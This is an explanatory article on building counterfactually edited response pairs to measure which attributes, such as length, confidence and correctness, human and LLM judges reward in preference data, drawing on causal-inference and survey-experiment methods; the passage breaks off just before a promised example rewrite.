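# Counterfactually edited response pairs in preference collection

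## Edited response pairs and the problem they address

Experimenters use counterfactually edited response pairs to find out which properties of a language model's answers people, or other models, reward. An experimenter takes one answer and rewrites it to change a single property, such as its length, tone or correctness. Judges then compare the two versions. The pairs are called "counterfactual" because the experimenter wants to know how a judge would have treated the same answer if that property had been different. The property that the edit aims to change is called the target attribute.

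Developers train and test chatbots with preference data, which are records of choices between answers. Edited response pairs are needed because ordinary preference data show which answer was chosen but not why.

### Collecting and using preferences

A model produces two answers to a prompt, usually a question or a request, and a judge picks the better one. The judge may be a paid rater, a chatbot user shown two replies side by side, or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to make the choice. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a five-point rating scale with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from early work at the AI company Anthropic that doesn't allow ties. Even when raters mark how strongly they prefer an answer, developers commonly reduce the mark to a binary signal before training, so that each record holds a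 prompt, a "chosen" response and a "rejected" one. Because "chosen" only means better than the alternative shown, as Lambert points out, both answers may be wrong.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use these choices to train a reward model, which is usually a language model with a small extra layer. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number as a score. The chatbot then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the chatbot towards the kinds of answers that score well.

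Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, does without the separate reward model. It derives a score from the chatbot's own probabilities. For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the implicit score is

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference copy, and the constant $\beta$ governs how far the first may drift from the second. Training pushes up the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

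Developers also use choices for evaluation. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors vote between two models' answers, and the site ranks models using the votes. In both training and evaluation, a property that helps responses win comparisons is rewarded, whether or not anyone intended it.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Standard reward models and DPO share a piece of statistics from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. It assigns each answer a hidden score $r(x, y)$ and puts the probability that a judge prefers the first answer to the second at

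$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change these chances. A developer fits a reward model by adjusting it to make the judges' choices as probable as possible.

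According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the formula assumes that preferences never run in a circle, that a single number captures everything the judge cares about, that only the difference between the two numbers matters, and that comparisons are independent of one another and do not depend on who is judging. Each of these assumptions can fail. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces circular preferences to different attributes deciding different comparisons. For example, a rater might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for brevity, and C to A for tone.

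In one dataset, real votes depart only slightly from the single-score model. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, examined 15,001 decisive Chatbot Arena votes on 32 models. Circular patterns accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the odds between models, compared with an average of 2.5% from sampling noise alone in simulated votes without any true circles. The excess is statistically significant but small, and Xing acknowledges that pooling many prompts and voters can itself create circles.

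Xing's other point matters more for interpreting preference data. When judges split evenly between two answers, the answers may be about equally good, as the Bradley-Terry model implies, or one may be much better and the judges miss a hard-to-find flaw in the other. Collecting more choices of the same kind cannot show which explanation is right.

### Why the win rate of longer answers is not a taste for length

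Suppose judges compare 100 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter answer, and a careful reader notes which answer in each pair is more complete. The figures below are invented.

| Invented data | Pairs | Wins for the longer answer | Win rate of the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer is more complete | 70 | 56 | 80% |
| Both are equally complete | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| Shorter answer is more complete | 10 | 2 | 20% |
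| All pairs | 100 | 68 | 68% |

The longer answer wins 68% of the time, but these judges are indifferent to length. When two answers are equally complete, the longer one wins half the time. When one is more complete, it wins 80% of the time, whether it is longer or shorter. The longer answer wins more often overall because most of the longer answers in this sample were also more complete. A different panel that did prefer long answers could have produced the same 68%.

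In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) counted features in 2,500 examples from a dataset that developers use to train reward models. When only one of the two responses used list formatting, human annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. When only one used specialist jargon, they chose it 54.4% of the time. Neither figure isolates a preference for lists or jargon, since responses with lists may also be better organised or more thorough. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) give the example of a dataset in which responses with negative sentiment also have more typos and sloppier formatting. Comparing the average scores of positive and negative responses could then suggest that sentiment has a large effect, even if the reward model's scores don't depend on it.

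One remedy is to compare like with like, as the middle row of the invented table does. This requires measuring completeness and every other relevant property that tends to accompany length. It also requires enough pairs in which length and those properties don't go together, and such pairs may be scarce. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) use this case as an example in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, noting that complete answers often need elaboration, so answers that are both complete and succinct are rare.

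They also tested how this scarcity affects a reward model. They used UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores each response separately for truthfulness and instruction following. They generated preference labels with a formula that weighted instruction following at 75% and truthfulness at 25%, then built training sets in which the two scores were more or less strongly correlated. On test pairs that resembled the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% with no correlation to 67.6% with a correlation of 0.9. On test pairs in which the two attributes tended to run in opposite directions, the same increase in correlation lowered accuracy from 64.5% to 57.8%. A developer who tested only on pairs like the training data would have seen little sign of the problem. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the experiment did not need an unusual setting to produce the problem.

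Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that changing the design of reward models helps only to a limited extent, and they call for data collection that deliberately controls the attributes. Editing a response is a direct way to control them.

### One answer and three edits

An edited pair is two versions of one response, edited with the aim that they differ only in the target attribute. Here is an invented example, a short answer to the prompt "Why do we have leap years?", with three edits.

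| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | I think it is because the Earth takes about 365.24 days to go round the Sun, so a 365-day calendar slips against the seasons. An extra day every four years should correct most of the slip. |
| Longer | I think it is because the Earth takes about 365.24 days to go all the way round the Sun, so a calendar that has only 365 days in it slips, little by little, against the seasons. Putting in an extra day once every four years should correct most of the slip that would otherwise build up over time. |
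| More confident | It is without doubt because the Earth takes about 365.24 days to go round the Sun, so a 365-day calendar slips against the seasons. An extra day every four years will correct most of the slip. |
| One fact wrong | I think it is because the Earth takes about 365.24 days to go round the Sun, so a 365-day calendar slips against the seasons. An extra day every five years should correct most of the slip. |

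The longer version has 58 words, compared with the original's 36, but adds no facts about leap years. The more confident version replaces the hedges and keeps the length and facts the same. The last version changes one word, "four" to "five". If judges choose the longer version over the original 68% of the time, they cannot be choosing it because it is more complete, since both versions explain the same things.

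The wrong version also shows why Xing's warning applies to edited pairs. If half the judges pick the five-year answer, it is more likely that many of them missed the mistake than that they do not mind it. In that case, the even split measures their attention.

Actual edits seldom change only the intended attribute, and any other difference they introduce is an off-target change. Bharadwaj and colleagues give a sample pair about the benefits of exercise, in which the short answer mentions heart health, muscles and stress. The lengthened answer adds jogging, cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day and the hormone cortisol. It therefore contains more information as well as more words, and a judge who prefers it might be responding to either the information or the length. Reber and colleagues found that when they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to rewrite a response to change some other attribute, it nearly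 always corrected typos as well.

### Edited pairs and regenerated pairs

An experimenter can also ask a model to answer the same prompt twice under different instructions. This produces a regenerated pair, whose two responses are written separately and may differ in much more than the attribute specified in the instructions.

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, placed a hidden instruction before each prompt to respond either "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or authoritatively and persuasively. They used a similar pair of instructions for simple and complex language. The instructions changed the tone as intended, which ratings confirmed, but they also changed other things. Under the cautious instruction, the share of responses that annotators marked as refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter and so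 contained fewer claims that could be false. Answers in simple language came across as less assertive.

Hosking and colleagues dealt with this by leaving refusals out of their main analysis. They also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate how often the responses actually contained it. Both steps are sensible, but they address only the differences that the experimenters thought to look for. An experimenter can list every word that changed between two versions of the leap-year answer, but this is harder with two separately written answers, which may share hardly a sentence.

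An advantage of regeneration is that the model writes both answers in its own words, whereas an edited answer can sound stilted. Regenerated pairs work well for testing which of two system prompts users prefer, but the additional refusals and missing claims make it hard to isolate the effect of confidence on a judge.

### Precedents in social science

Researchers have edited training texts for text classifiers on much the same principle, but changing one thing while holding the rest fixed has older precedents outside machine learning. In 1960 the psychologist Wallace Lambert (not the Lambert who wrote the textbook above) and three colleagues studied how listeners in Canada reacted to English and French. Their problem was that an English speaker and a French speaker also differ in voice and usually in what they are saying. According to their account, quoted at length in Soukup's *On matching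 speaker (dis)guises*, four bilingual men each read the same passage of philosophical prose, once in French and once in English translation. The experimenters mixed these eight recordings with two by other men and told the listeners that they would hear ten different voices. This design, which became the matched-guise test, varied the language while holding the speaker and the message fixed, although translation also changed the wording.

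Soukup questions the need for the disguise, since Lambert and his colleagues never explained why listeners had to believe that the speakers were different people. In a pilot run in Oman that Soukup describes, a listener recognised his own aunt in both languages and still rated her as sounding much less educated in one of them. This is relevant to edited pairs because a judge who sees two versions of the leap-year answer side by side will notice at once that they are the same answer. One listener's ratings are weak evidence, but they show that recognising the match does not always remove the difference in judgement.

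The other well-known precedent is a 2004 hiring study, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés. They typically sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés. At each quality level, they randomly assigned a distinctively African-American name to one résumé and a distinctively White name to the other. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65% of the time, compared with 6.45% for those with African-American names. Unlike the listeners in the matched-guise test, no employer compared two copies of one document. Random assignment instead made experience, schooling, address and layout equal on average across the two groups, so the gap can only come from the names.

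Before the experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan asked people in public places in Chicago to guess the race of a person with each name, and dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome that many failed to recognise as African-American. A test of whether a change registers as intended is called a manipulation check. This one could not rule out that employers also took the names as a sign of social class, so the economists compared callbacks for each name with the education of mothers who had given it to their children, and found little relationship. The words "without doubt" in the leap-year answer are similarly ambiguous, since a judge may take them as a confident tone or as evidence that the writer knows the subject.

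## Choosing the attribute and the effect to estimate

Before rewriting a response, an experimenter has to decide which attribute to change and which comparison will count as its effect. These decisions determine what the experimenter can conclude from the results, and collecting more judgements afterwards cannot make up for a poor choice.

### The attribute effect

Statisticians define a causal effect by comparing potential outcomes, which are the results that the same case would show with a treatment and without it. Reber and colleagues apply this idea to reward models. Take a prompt $X$, a version $Y(1)$ of the response that has the target attribute, and a version $Y(0)$ that lacks it but is otherwise identical. If $R$ is the judge's score, the attribute effect is

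$$\mathbb{E}[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0))],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over the prompts and responses that the experimenter cares about. An ordinary dataset holds only one of the two versions, so someone has to write the other. The prompt appears in the formula because some attributes depend on it. A recipe is helpful as a reply to a question about cooking but not as a reply to one about history.

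In the formula, the attribute is either present or absent. Length is a matter of degree, so the experimenter also has to specify how much longer the longer version will be. Lengthening a response from 36 words to 58 may have quite a different effect from lengthening it to 400.

When judges choose between versions instead of scoring them, the natural summary is the preference rate, where 50% means no preference on average. The preference rate and the average score can lead to different conclusions. Suppose an edit adds three points to a quarter of the responses and takes one point from the rest, for an average change of zero. Under the Bradley-Terry model, judges would choose the edited version about 95% of the time in the first group and 27% in the second, for an overall preference rate of 44%. A developer who trains a chatbot on reward scores will probably care more about the average score,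 while someone studying a leaderboard that counts votes will want the preference rate.

### Adding an attribute and removing it

An experimenter can start from responses that lack the attribute and add it, or start from responses that have it and take it away. Let $W$ be 1 if the original response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. The average effect among responses that have the attribute is

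$$\mathbb{E}[R(X, Y(1)) - R(X, Y(0)) \mid W = 1],$$

and the average effect among those that lack it is the same expression with $W = 0$. Both subtract the score without the attribute from the score with it, so a positive number always means that the judge rewards the attribute.

The two averages can differ because they describe different responses. Writers tend to use lists where lists suit the content. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 responses contain lists, mostly recipes and instructions, and that turning those lists into prose lowers the score by 0.6 points on average. The other 800 are mostly conversational replies, and putting lists into them lowers the score by 0.1 points. The effect of lists is then +0.6 among responses that have them and −0.1 among responses that don't. The overall attribute effect is

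$$0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times (-0.1) = 0.04.$$

An experimenter who reported only this last figure would conclude that lists hardly matter to the judge. With the same judge and edits, but equal numbers of both kinds of response, the figure would be 0.25.

Which average to use depends on the decision. A developer wondering whether a chatbot should add lists to more of its replies needs the figure of −0.1, and one considering a ban on lists needs the +0.6. Reber and colleagues found substantial gaps of this kind in real reward models, and they see no reason to expect the averages to agree. Gaps can also come from the edits. If a rewriter corrects typos as it edits, the corrections favour the rewritten text, which is the version without the attribute when the rewriter removes it and the version with the attribute when the rewriter adds it. A double rewrite compares two texts that have both been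 rewritten, which is meant to cancel such unintended changes.

### The rewriting instruction defines the attribute

"Longer" needs a more precise definition before anyone can edit for it. Each of these instructions would lengthen the leap-year answer, but each would produce a different experiment.

| Instruction to the rewriter | What the leap-year answer gains |
|---|---|
| Say the same thing in more words | "that would otherwise build up over time" |
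| Add an example | "For instance, 2024 was a leap year and 2028 will be one." |
| Explain in more detail | "The leftover 0.24 of a day adds up to almost a full day in four years." |

A judge might reasonably dislike some ways of lengthening a response and welcome others. If one research team finds that judges reward length and another finds that they don't, the two may have given their rewriters different instructions. Reber and colleagues make the same point about helpfulness. An instruction to make a response "more helpful" leaves the meaning to the rewriting model, whereas a request for "additional relevant information or clarification" is more specific. They recommend reading the rewrites, adjusting the instruction and trying again. Since each adjustment can change the attribute, a report of the result should include the final wording.

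The attribute does not apply to every response. When Reber and colleagues asked GPT-4o to alter the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, it produced a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size" or "frustratingly square". They therefore used only datasets in which the attribute made sense for every response. This is a sound choice, but it limits their results to responses of that kind.

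Experimenters sometimes find an attribute to test by reading responses that judges liked. Egami, Fong and colleagues (2022), in *How to make causal inferences using texts*, warn that deriving the features of a text from the same data used to estimate their effects can lead to overfitting, in which chance patterns look like real effects. They recommend splitting the sample, which for edited pairs means choosing the attribute from one set of responses and testing it on another.

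### Attributes that cannot be separated in text

An experimenter can change how confident a response sounds only by changing its words, which risks changing other attributes too. For this reason, Fong and Grimmer call an attribute like confidence a latent treatment in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*.

Assigning texts to readers at random makes the groups of readers comparable, but the texts can still differ in features other than the one being studied. In a made-up example from Fong and Grimmer, negative campaign advertisements lower turnout by 8 percentage points, but comparing averages gives a drop of 10.7 points because discussing policy raises turnout and fewer of the negative advertisements do so. The comparison is right only if the other features are equally common in both groups of texts or have no effect on the outcome.

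The problem is common. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles from 2015 to 2019 in two leading political science journals, all of which used texts as treatments. In 66% of the 29 survey experiments, the effect that researchers attributed to one feature of the text might have come from another.

Careful editing removes many of these extra differences, but some are built into the language. Extra words in a response either add content, which changes how informative it is, or repeat content, which makes it more redundant, so no edit changes length alone. When a feature occurs only together with the target attribute, Fong and Grimmer suggest either measuring the feature and adjusting for it or treating it as part of the attribute. For length, the second option is often more honest. An experimenter who lengthens responses by restating them can report the effect of "length through restatement", but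 not the effect of length in general.

Sentiment raises the same difficulty in factual answers. When GPT-4o rewrote one response in Reber and colleagues' sample to be negative, several vegetables described as "popular choices" became "unpopular choices", which changed the factual claim. In an answer about a criminal justice degree, the rewriter changed "able to" into "unable to", and the reward model's score fell from 0.107 to 0.039. This drop can't be attributed to sentiment alone, because the edit also reversed what the answer said. In a film review, though, sentiment is most of the content, so the experimenter wants this kind of reversal.

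### What judges infer from an edit

Even a perfectly controlled edit can change what a judge believes about the parts of the response that stayed the same. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) applies the lens model of judgement to chatbot answers. In this model, readers can't observe a quality such as informativeness directly, so they infer it from cues such as length and formatting. Confident wording can serve as a cue to correctness, and the paper cites earlier research which found that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are.

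Political scientists have studied this problem under the name of information equivalence. In *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) consider two versions of a scenario equivalent if people would hold the same beliefs about background features after reading either one. Let $B(1)$ be what a judge would believe about the facts in the leap-year answer after reading the confident version, and $B(0)$ what the same judge would believe after reading the hedged one. Equivalence requires $B(1) = B(0)$ for every judge. If it fails, the measured effect combines judges' reactions to the tone with their reactions to what they inferred about the facts.

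Dafoe and colleagues tested the requirement on 3,080 Americans, who read about a country that was building nuclear weapons. Some read that the country was a democracy and others that it wasn't. The researchers then asked about ten background features that the country's present form of government could not have influenced, such as its region, religion and wealth ten years earlier. The two groups gave significantly different answers on all ten. Those told it was a democracy pictured a richer, more Christian country that was more likely to be an American ally. These assumptions could have affected whether they supported an attack, whatever they thought of democracies as such.

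An experimenter can run a similar check, known as a placebo test, on edited responses. Both versions of the leap-year answer give the year as 365.24 days. If judges who read the confident version are more likely to believe that figure, the edit changed their beliefs about a fact that the rewriter left unchanged.

Preventing the inference is harder than detecting it. In the democracy experiment, asking people to treat the scenario as general and not about any real country did little to prevent it. Stating the country's alliances and trade reduced the differences in beliefs about those matters, but large differences remained in beliefs about religion, race and oil. The best remedy was a story in which chance decided the form of government, which gave readers less reason to infer anything else about the country. In one version a president survived an assassination attempt, and in the other the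 president died and the army seized power.

An experimenter could tell judges that a coin toss decided how confidently each edited response was worded, but judges might not believe it. When Dafoe and colleagues used a lottery to assign childcare places in another scenario, they reduced but did not eliminate the differences in background beliefs.

These inferences do more damage in some experiments than in others. In the democracy experiment, people were less willing to attack a democracy in every version of the scenario, so the main conclusion held. The inference may also be part of what an experimenter wants to measure. Chatbot users will not know how an answer got its tone and will draw their usual conclusions from it, so an experimenter who wants to predict their choices should let participants do the same.

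### Holding perceived correctness fixed

The total effect of tone includes everything that follows from changing it, including any change in whether the judge believes the answer. A narrower question is how much tone would matter if that belief stayed the same. Let $S(t, m)$ be the score that a judge would give to a response with tone $t$ while holding belief $m$ about its correctness, and let $M(t)$ be the belief that the judge would form after reading tone $t$. With 1 for confident and 0 for hedged, the two effects are

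$$\text{total effect} = \mathbb{E}[S(1, M(1)) - S(0, M(0))],$$

$$\text{effect with belief fixed at } m = \mathbb{E}[S(1, m) - S(0, m)].$$

The second quantity is called the controlled direct effect. *Explaining Causal Findings Without Bias* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2016) recommends it to researchers who want to rule out a competing explanation. Its value may differ between judges who believe the answer is right and judges who believe it is wrong.

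An estimate can show an effect where none exists if it compares the tones only among judges who gave the same reply when asked whether the answer is correct. In the invented data below, 100 judges read the hedged version and another 100 read the confident one. Half of each group are lenient and half are strict. Lenient judges give the answer 8 out of 10 and strict judges give it 4, whatever the tone. But only half of the lenient judges who read the hedged version rate it correct, while all of those who read the confident version do. Strict judges rate neither version correct.

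| Invented data | Hedged version | Confident version |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, all judges | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Judges who rated the answer correct | 25 lenient | 50 lenient |
| Their average score | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Judges who rated the answer incorrect | 25 lenient, 50 strict | 50 strict |
| Their average score | 5.3 | 4.0 |

Tone has no effect on any judge's score. Yet among judges who rated the answer incorrect, the confident version scores 1.3 points lower, so they appear to penalize confidence. The gap arises because the confident wording moved the lenient judges out of this group, leaving only the strict ones. The comparison is therefore between two different mixes of judges, and it loses the benefit of assigning them at random.

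Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain that this bias can be any size and go in either direction. A larger sample doesn't remove it. They reviewed 75 experimental studies from leading political science journals and found that 46.7% had controlled for, or selected cases by, something the treatment could have affected. Showing both versions to every judge doesn't avoid the problem if the analysis then keeps only judges who rated the two equally correct. The tone didn't affect those judges' correctness ratings, and they may be more knowledgeable or attentive than the rest.

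A better approach is for the experimenter to set the belief. The experimenter could tell some judges, chosen at random, that an expert has checked the answer and found it correct, and then vary the tone as before. The effect of tone among these judges estimates its effect with belief in correctness fixed, provided that they accept the statement and that it changes nothing else. The second condition is hard to meet. Dafoe and colleagues repeated a study in which Americans considered welfare applicants with typically black or white names, but added an assessment of each applicant as a worker. This reduced the differences in what people assumed about the applicants, but people still drew different conclusions about the applicants' childhood poverty and future children. Similarly, an expert's approval might convince judges that an answer is correct but leave them to guess at the writer's expertise.

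Dividing judges by something measured beforehand, such as how much they know about calendars, is safer. However, Blackwell, Brown and colleagues (2025) point out in *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* that the earlier question may change how people respond to the treatment. For example, a quiz about calendars might prompt judges to check the arithmetic in the answer.

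### Crossing tone with correctness

The effect of an attribute may depend on the rest of the response. A single edited pair cannot show this, but a factorial design, which combines the values of two or more attributes, can. With two values each for tone and correctness, the leap-year answer needs four versions: right and hedged, right and confident, wrong and hedged, and wrong and confident. The wrong and confident version says that an extra day every five years "will correct most of the slip". Suppose an experimenter shows each version to a separate random group of judges, who give it these invented average scores out of 10.

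| Invented data | Hedged | Confident | Effect of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7.0 | 7.4 | +0.4 |
| Wrong | 4.0 | 6.0 | +2.0 |
| Effect of correctness | +3.0 | +1.4 | |

The main effect of an attribute is its effect averaged over the values of the other attribute. Here the main effect of confidence is

$$\frac{0.4 + 2.0}{2} = 1.2,$$

and the main effect of correctness is

$$\frac{3.0 + 1.4}{2} = 2.2.$$

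The interaction measures how far the effect of one attribute depends on the other. Subtracting the effect of confidence on the wrong answer from its effect on the correct one gives

$$0.4 - 2.0 = -1.6.$$

The effect of correctness in the confident versions minus its effect in the hedged versions is the same figure, $1.4 - 3.0 = -1.6$.

Confident wording raises the score by 0.4 points when the answer is correct and by 2 points when it is wrong, so an experimenter who edited only the correct answer might have concluded that tone hardly matters. Similarly, a planted error lowers the score by 3 points in the hedged answer but by less than half as much in the confident one, so someone who tested only the hedged answer might have thought the judges were good at catching mistakes.

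The scores don't show why this happens. Confident wording may persuade judges that the wrong answer is right, or judges may notice the error and forgive it because the answer reads well. Varying tone and actual correctness independently doesn't control whether judges believe an answer is correct, so separating these explanations would also require controlling that belief. An interaction can also arise because the scale has an upper limit. If correct answers already score close to 10, confidence can't raise their scores much, but that can't explain the pattern here because correct answers score around 7.

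### Conjoint experiments

Every additional two-valued attribute doubles the number of versions, so ten attributes would require 1,024. Conjoint experiments, which are common in market research and political science, deal with this by varying many attributes at once and showing each person only a few of the combinations. *From Prompts to Preferences* (Brauner, 2026) describes a survey platform that allows up to six attributes with up to four values each, for a maximum of 4,096 combinations. The software selects a subset in which the attributes vary nearly independently, so that a researcher can estimate their effects separately.

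The usual result is an average marginal component effect, which is the effect of changing one attribute averaged over the combinations of all the others. The main effect of 1.2 for confidence is a small example, and it gives equal weight to correct and wrong answers. If 90% of a chatbot's answers are correct, a more realistic average would be

$$0.9 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 2.0 = 0.56.$$

The average effect has fallen by more than half, even though the judges haven't changed. A conjoint study that reports only averages also omits the interaction, the most important result in the table.

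Conjoint studies usually present each option as a table of attributes, a format that works better for apartments or job candidates than for prose. Brauner's platform can instead send the chosen attributes to a language model, which writes three to five sentences describing each combination. Like regenerated pairs, these descriptions may differ in ways that the researcher didn't choose. Some combinations may also be implausible. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of a Western European democracy that applies Sharia law in criminal trials. A 30-word answer with five worked examples would be similarly implausible.

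Fong and Grimmer controlled the text more closely when they tested whether mentioning past American commitments to Hong Kong would increase Americans' support for protesters there. Each respondent read a text containing two or three arguments, drawn at random from seven kinds. The researchers wrote 100 versions of the argument about commitments and several versions of each of the others, which made 555,660 different texts possible. Mentioning the commitments raised support, measured on a scale from 0 to 100, by 5.2 points among 1,983 respondents in 2019 and by 2.7 points among 2,072 in 2020.

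Having many versions also let Fong and Grimmer answer an objection after the experiment. Texts that mentioned the commitments were more likely to contain dates from the late 1980s and early 1990s, which might have influenced readers. Because only some texts contained such dates, the researchers could adjust for them, and the effects became 4.7 and 2.5 points. With only one text per condition, they would have had to run a new experiment.

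Most survey experiments use only one text for each condition, and Fong and Grimmer warn that the result then applies only to texts that share its other features. The same limit applies to a study of confidence that edits a single answer, or that always uses the phrase "without doubt". Editing many answers and expressing confidence in many ways makes the result depend less on any one answer or phrase.

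### When a preference is a bias

An effect on scores or choices shows what judges reward. Determining whether they are wrong to reward it requires a standard of quality that doesn't come from their own choices.

In the invented scores for the leap-year answer, judges give the correct answer 0.4 points more when it sounds confident. This preference may be reasonable, because the facts about leap years are well established and hedging them serves little purpose. Judges also give the wrong answer 2 points more when it sounds confident. If the standard is that answers shouldn't mislead people, this preference is a bias, because a confident error is more likely to be believed. Since judges favour confidence in both cases, telling the cases apart requires an answer key.

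In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) assume that an answer's true quality depends only on attributes such as factuality and relevance, which a language model identifies for each question. They class features such as length and formatting as spurious, meaning that they may correlate with people's preferences but don't determine quality. This assumption is workable for training a reward model, but it makes any reward for length an error by definition, so no experiment on judges could show otherwise.

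A single standard may not suit everyone. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 responses rated by 1,396 people in PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with 21 language models. People who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who asked for longer answers gave it more. These associations come from unedited responses, so length may be a proxy for something else, but they suggest that length is part of what makes an answer good for some users.

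Experimenters often use human judges as the standard for an LLM judge. If the model rewards confidence much more than people do on the same edited pairs, it is a poor substitute for them. But a model can match people and still be wrong, as when both give 6 out of 10 to a confident answer that leap years are five years apart.

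## Writing the edits and checking them

After choosing an attribute, an experimenter needs two versions of each response that differ in that attribute. People can edit the response by hand, a program can apply fixed rules, or a language model can rewrite the text. The experimenter can also regenerate the response under a different system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot before the conversation begins. Any of these methods can change other attributes too, so the experimenter has to check the results.

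### Four ways to make the versions

| Method | Control over the target attribute | What else tends to change | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing by hand | Close, if all editors follow the same guidelines | Wording, according to each editor's habits | High for every response |
| Fixed rules | Exact for anything a program can find and replace | Grammar or meaning, where a rule misfires | Low once someone has written the rules |
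| Rewriting by a language model | Good with a specific instruction | Certainty, typos, length and sometimes facts | Low for the edits, higher for the checks |
| Regenerating under another system prompt | Loose | Content, structure and other aspects of style | Low for the responses, but off-target changes are hard to trace |

A human editor can see that "should" is a hedge in "should correct most of the slip" but advice in "you should see a doctor". However, editing by hand takes time. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, note that it limited an earlier experiment on peer review to abstracts. They wanted language models to review 504 machine-learning papers in full, so they used a model to write the edited versions.

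Fixed rules work best on formatting. A program can delete the asterisks and hash signs that mark bold text and headings without changing any words. Rules for words are riskier because they ignore context. Replacing every "should" with "will" works for the leap-year answer, but it turns advice to see a doctor into a prediction.

Language models write fluent edits cheaply. For *VAPR*, Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025) spent about $300 on 30,000 edits by GPT-4o, or roughly one cent each.

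Regeneration gives the least control, as Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*. They tested 13 styles that chatbot researchers often request, such as friendly, professional and helpful. Eight models answered the same messages with and without an instruction such as "Please be friendly in your response", aiming for the same number of words. Another model compared the styled and neutral responses on all 13 styles. On the 12 styles that the instruction didn't name, the styled responses' win rates differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 percentage points. They would have been about 50% if each instruction had affected only the style it named.

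Some of this overlap is unavoidable, since informative answers are usually helpful too. A less obvious side effect appeared in everyday conversation, where asking for friendliness made responses less professional in six of the eight models. One model's friendly responses won only 16% of the comparisons on professionalism. Cho and colleagues looked closely at another model and found that its friendly responses added reassurance, offers of help and follow-ups, so the content had changed as well as the tone.

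Cho and colleagues tried to correct side effects between pairs of styles by naming the side effect in the prompt, as in "be friendly but professional". Across these pairs, the win rate for the affected style moved 28.5 points in the desired direction, but the win rate for the requested style fell by 13.5 points.

### Unrequested changes in certainty

Changes in certainty are harder to spot than GPT-4o's habit of correcting typos. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had five models paraphrase 397 scientific findings and rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times*. The models also paraphrased and simplified 800 sentences from radiology reports. An LLM judge compared each result with its source and decided which stated the main finding more confidently, or that neither clearly did. The judge saw every pair in both orders, and if it picked a different text each time,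 the pair counted as a tie.

Depending on the model, plain paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific findings, 44.3% to 75.3% of the news versions, and 12.5% to 38.3% of the radiology sentences. Three of the five models raised the certainty of scientific findings 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while the other two raised and lowered it about equally often.

These figures depend on the LLM judge, so Belem and colleagues compared it with people. They analysed answers from 129 participants, who each compared 20 pairs from a set of 240 without knowing which text a model had written. The participants agreed only weakly with one another, scoring 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge's answers had a correlation of 0.47 with the participants' average view, compared with 0.34 for a typical participant. The judge is therefore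 a reasonable guide to average perceptions, but its verdict on any one pair is uncertain. In an earlier test with a slightly different prompt, it reported a change in 13 of 100 pairs that were meant to be equally certain. Some of the changes in the main results are probably noise too, but most are unlikely to be.

Telling the models to preserve meaning, invent nothing and keep the same degree of certainty reduced the average share of paraphrases with altered certainty from 50.6% to 40.1%, and of news versions from 64.3% to 41.9%. Increases and decreases in certainty also became about equally common, which helps in experiments on other attributes, such as length. If a rewriter consistently raises certainty while lengthening responses, the experimenter may conclude that judges prefer length when they actually prefer confidence. Balanced errors mostly add noise, provided that judges reward added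 certainty about as much as they penalize lost certainty.

Making the models less random, so that they always chose the most probable next word, led them to change certainty more often. The same judge also found a change in certainty in 23.9% of the news versions of these findings published by human journalists, although no one had told the journalists to preserve the original wording.

### A weak instruction and a better one

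An experimenter might begin with this instruction for the leap-year answer:

> Make this answer sound more confident.

A rewriter could reasonably return the following invented text:

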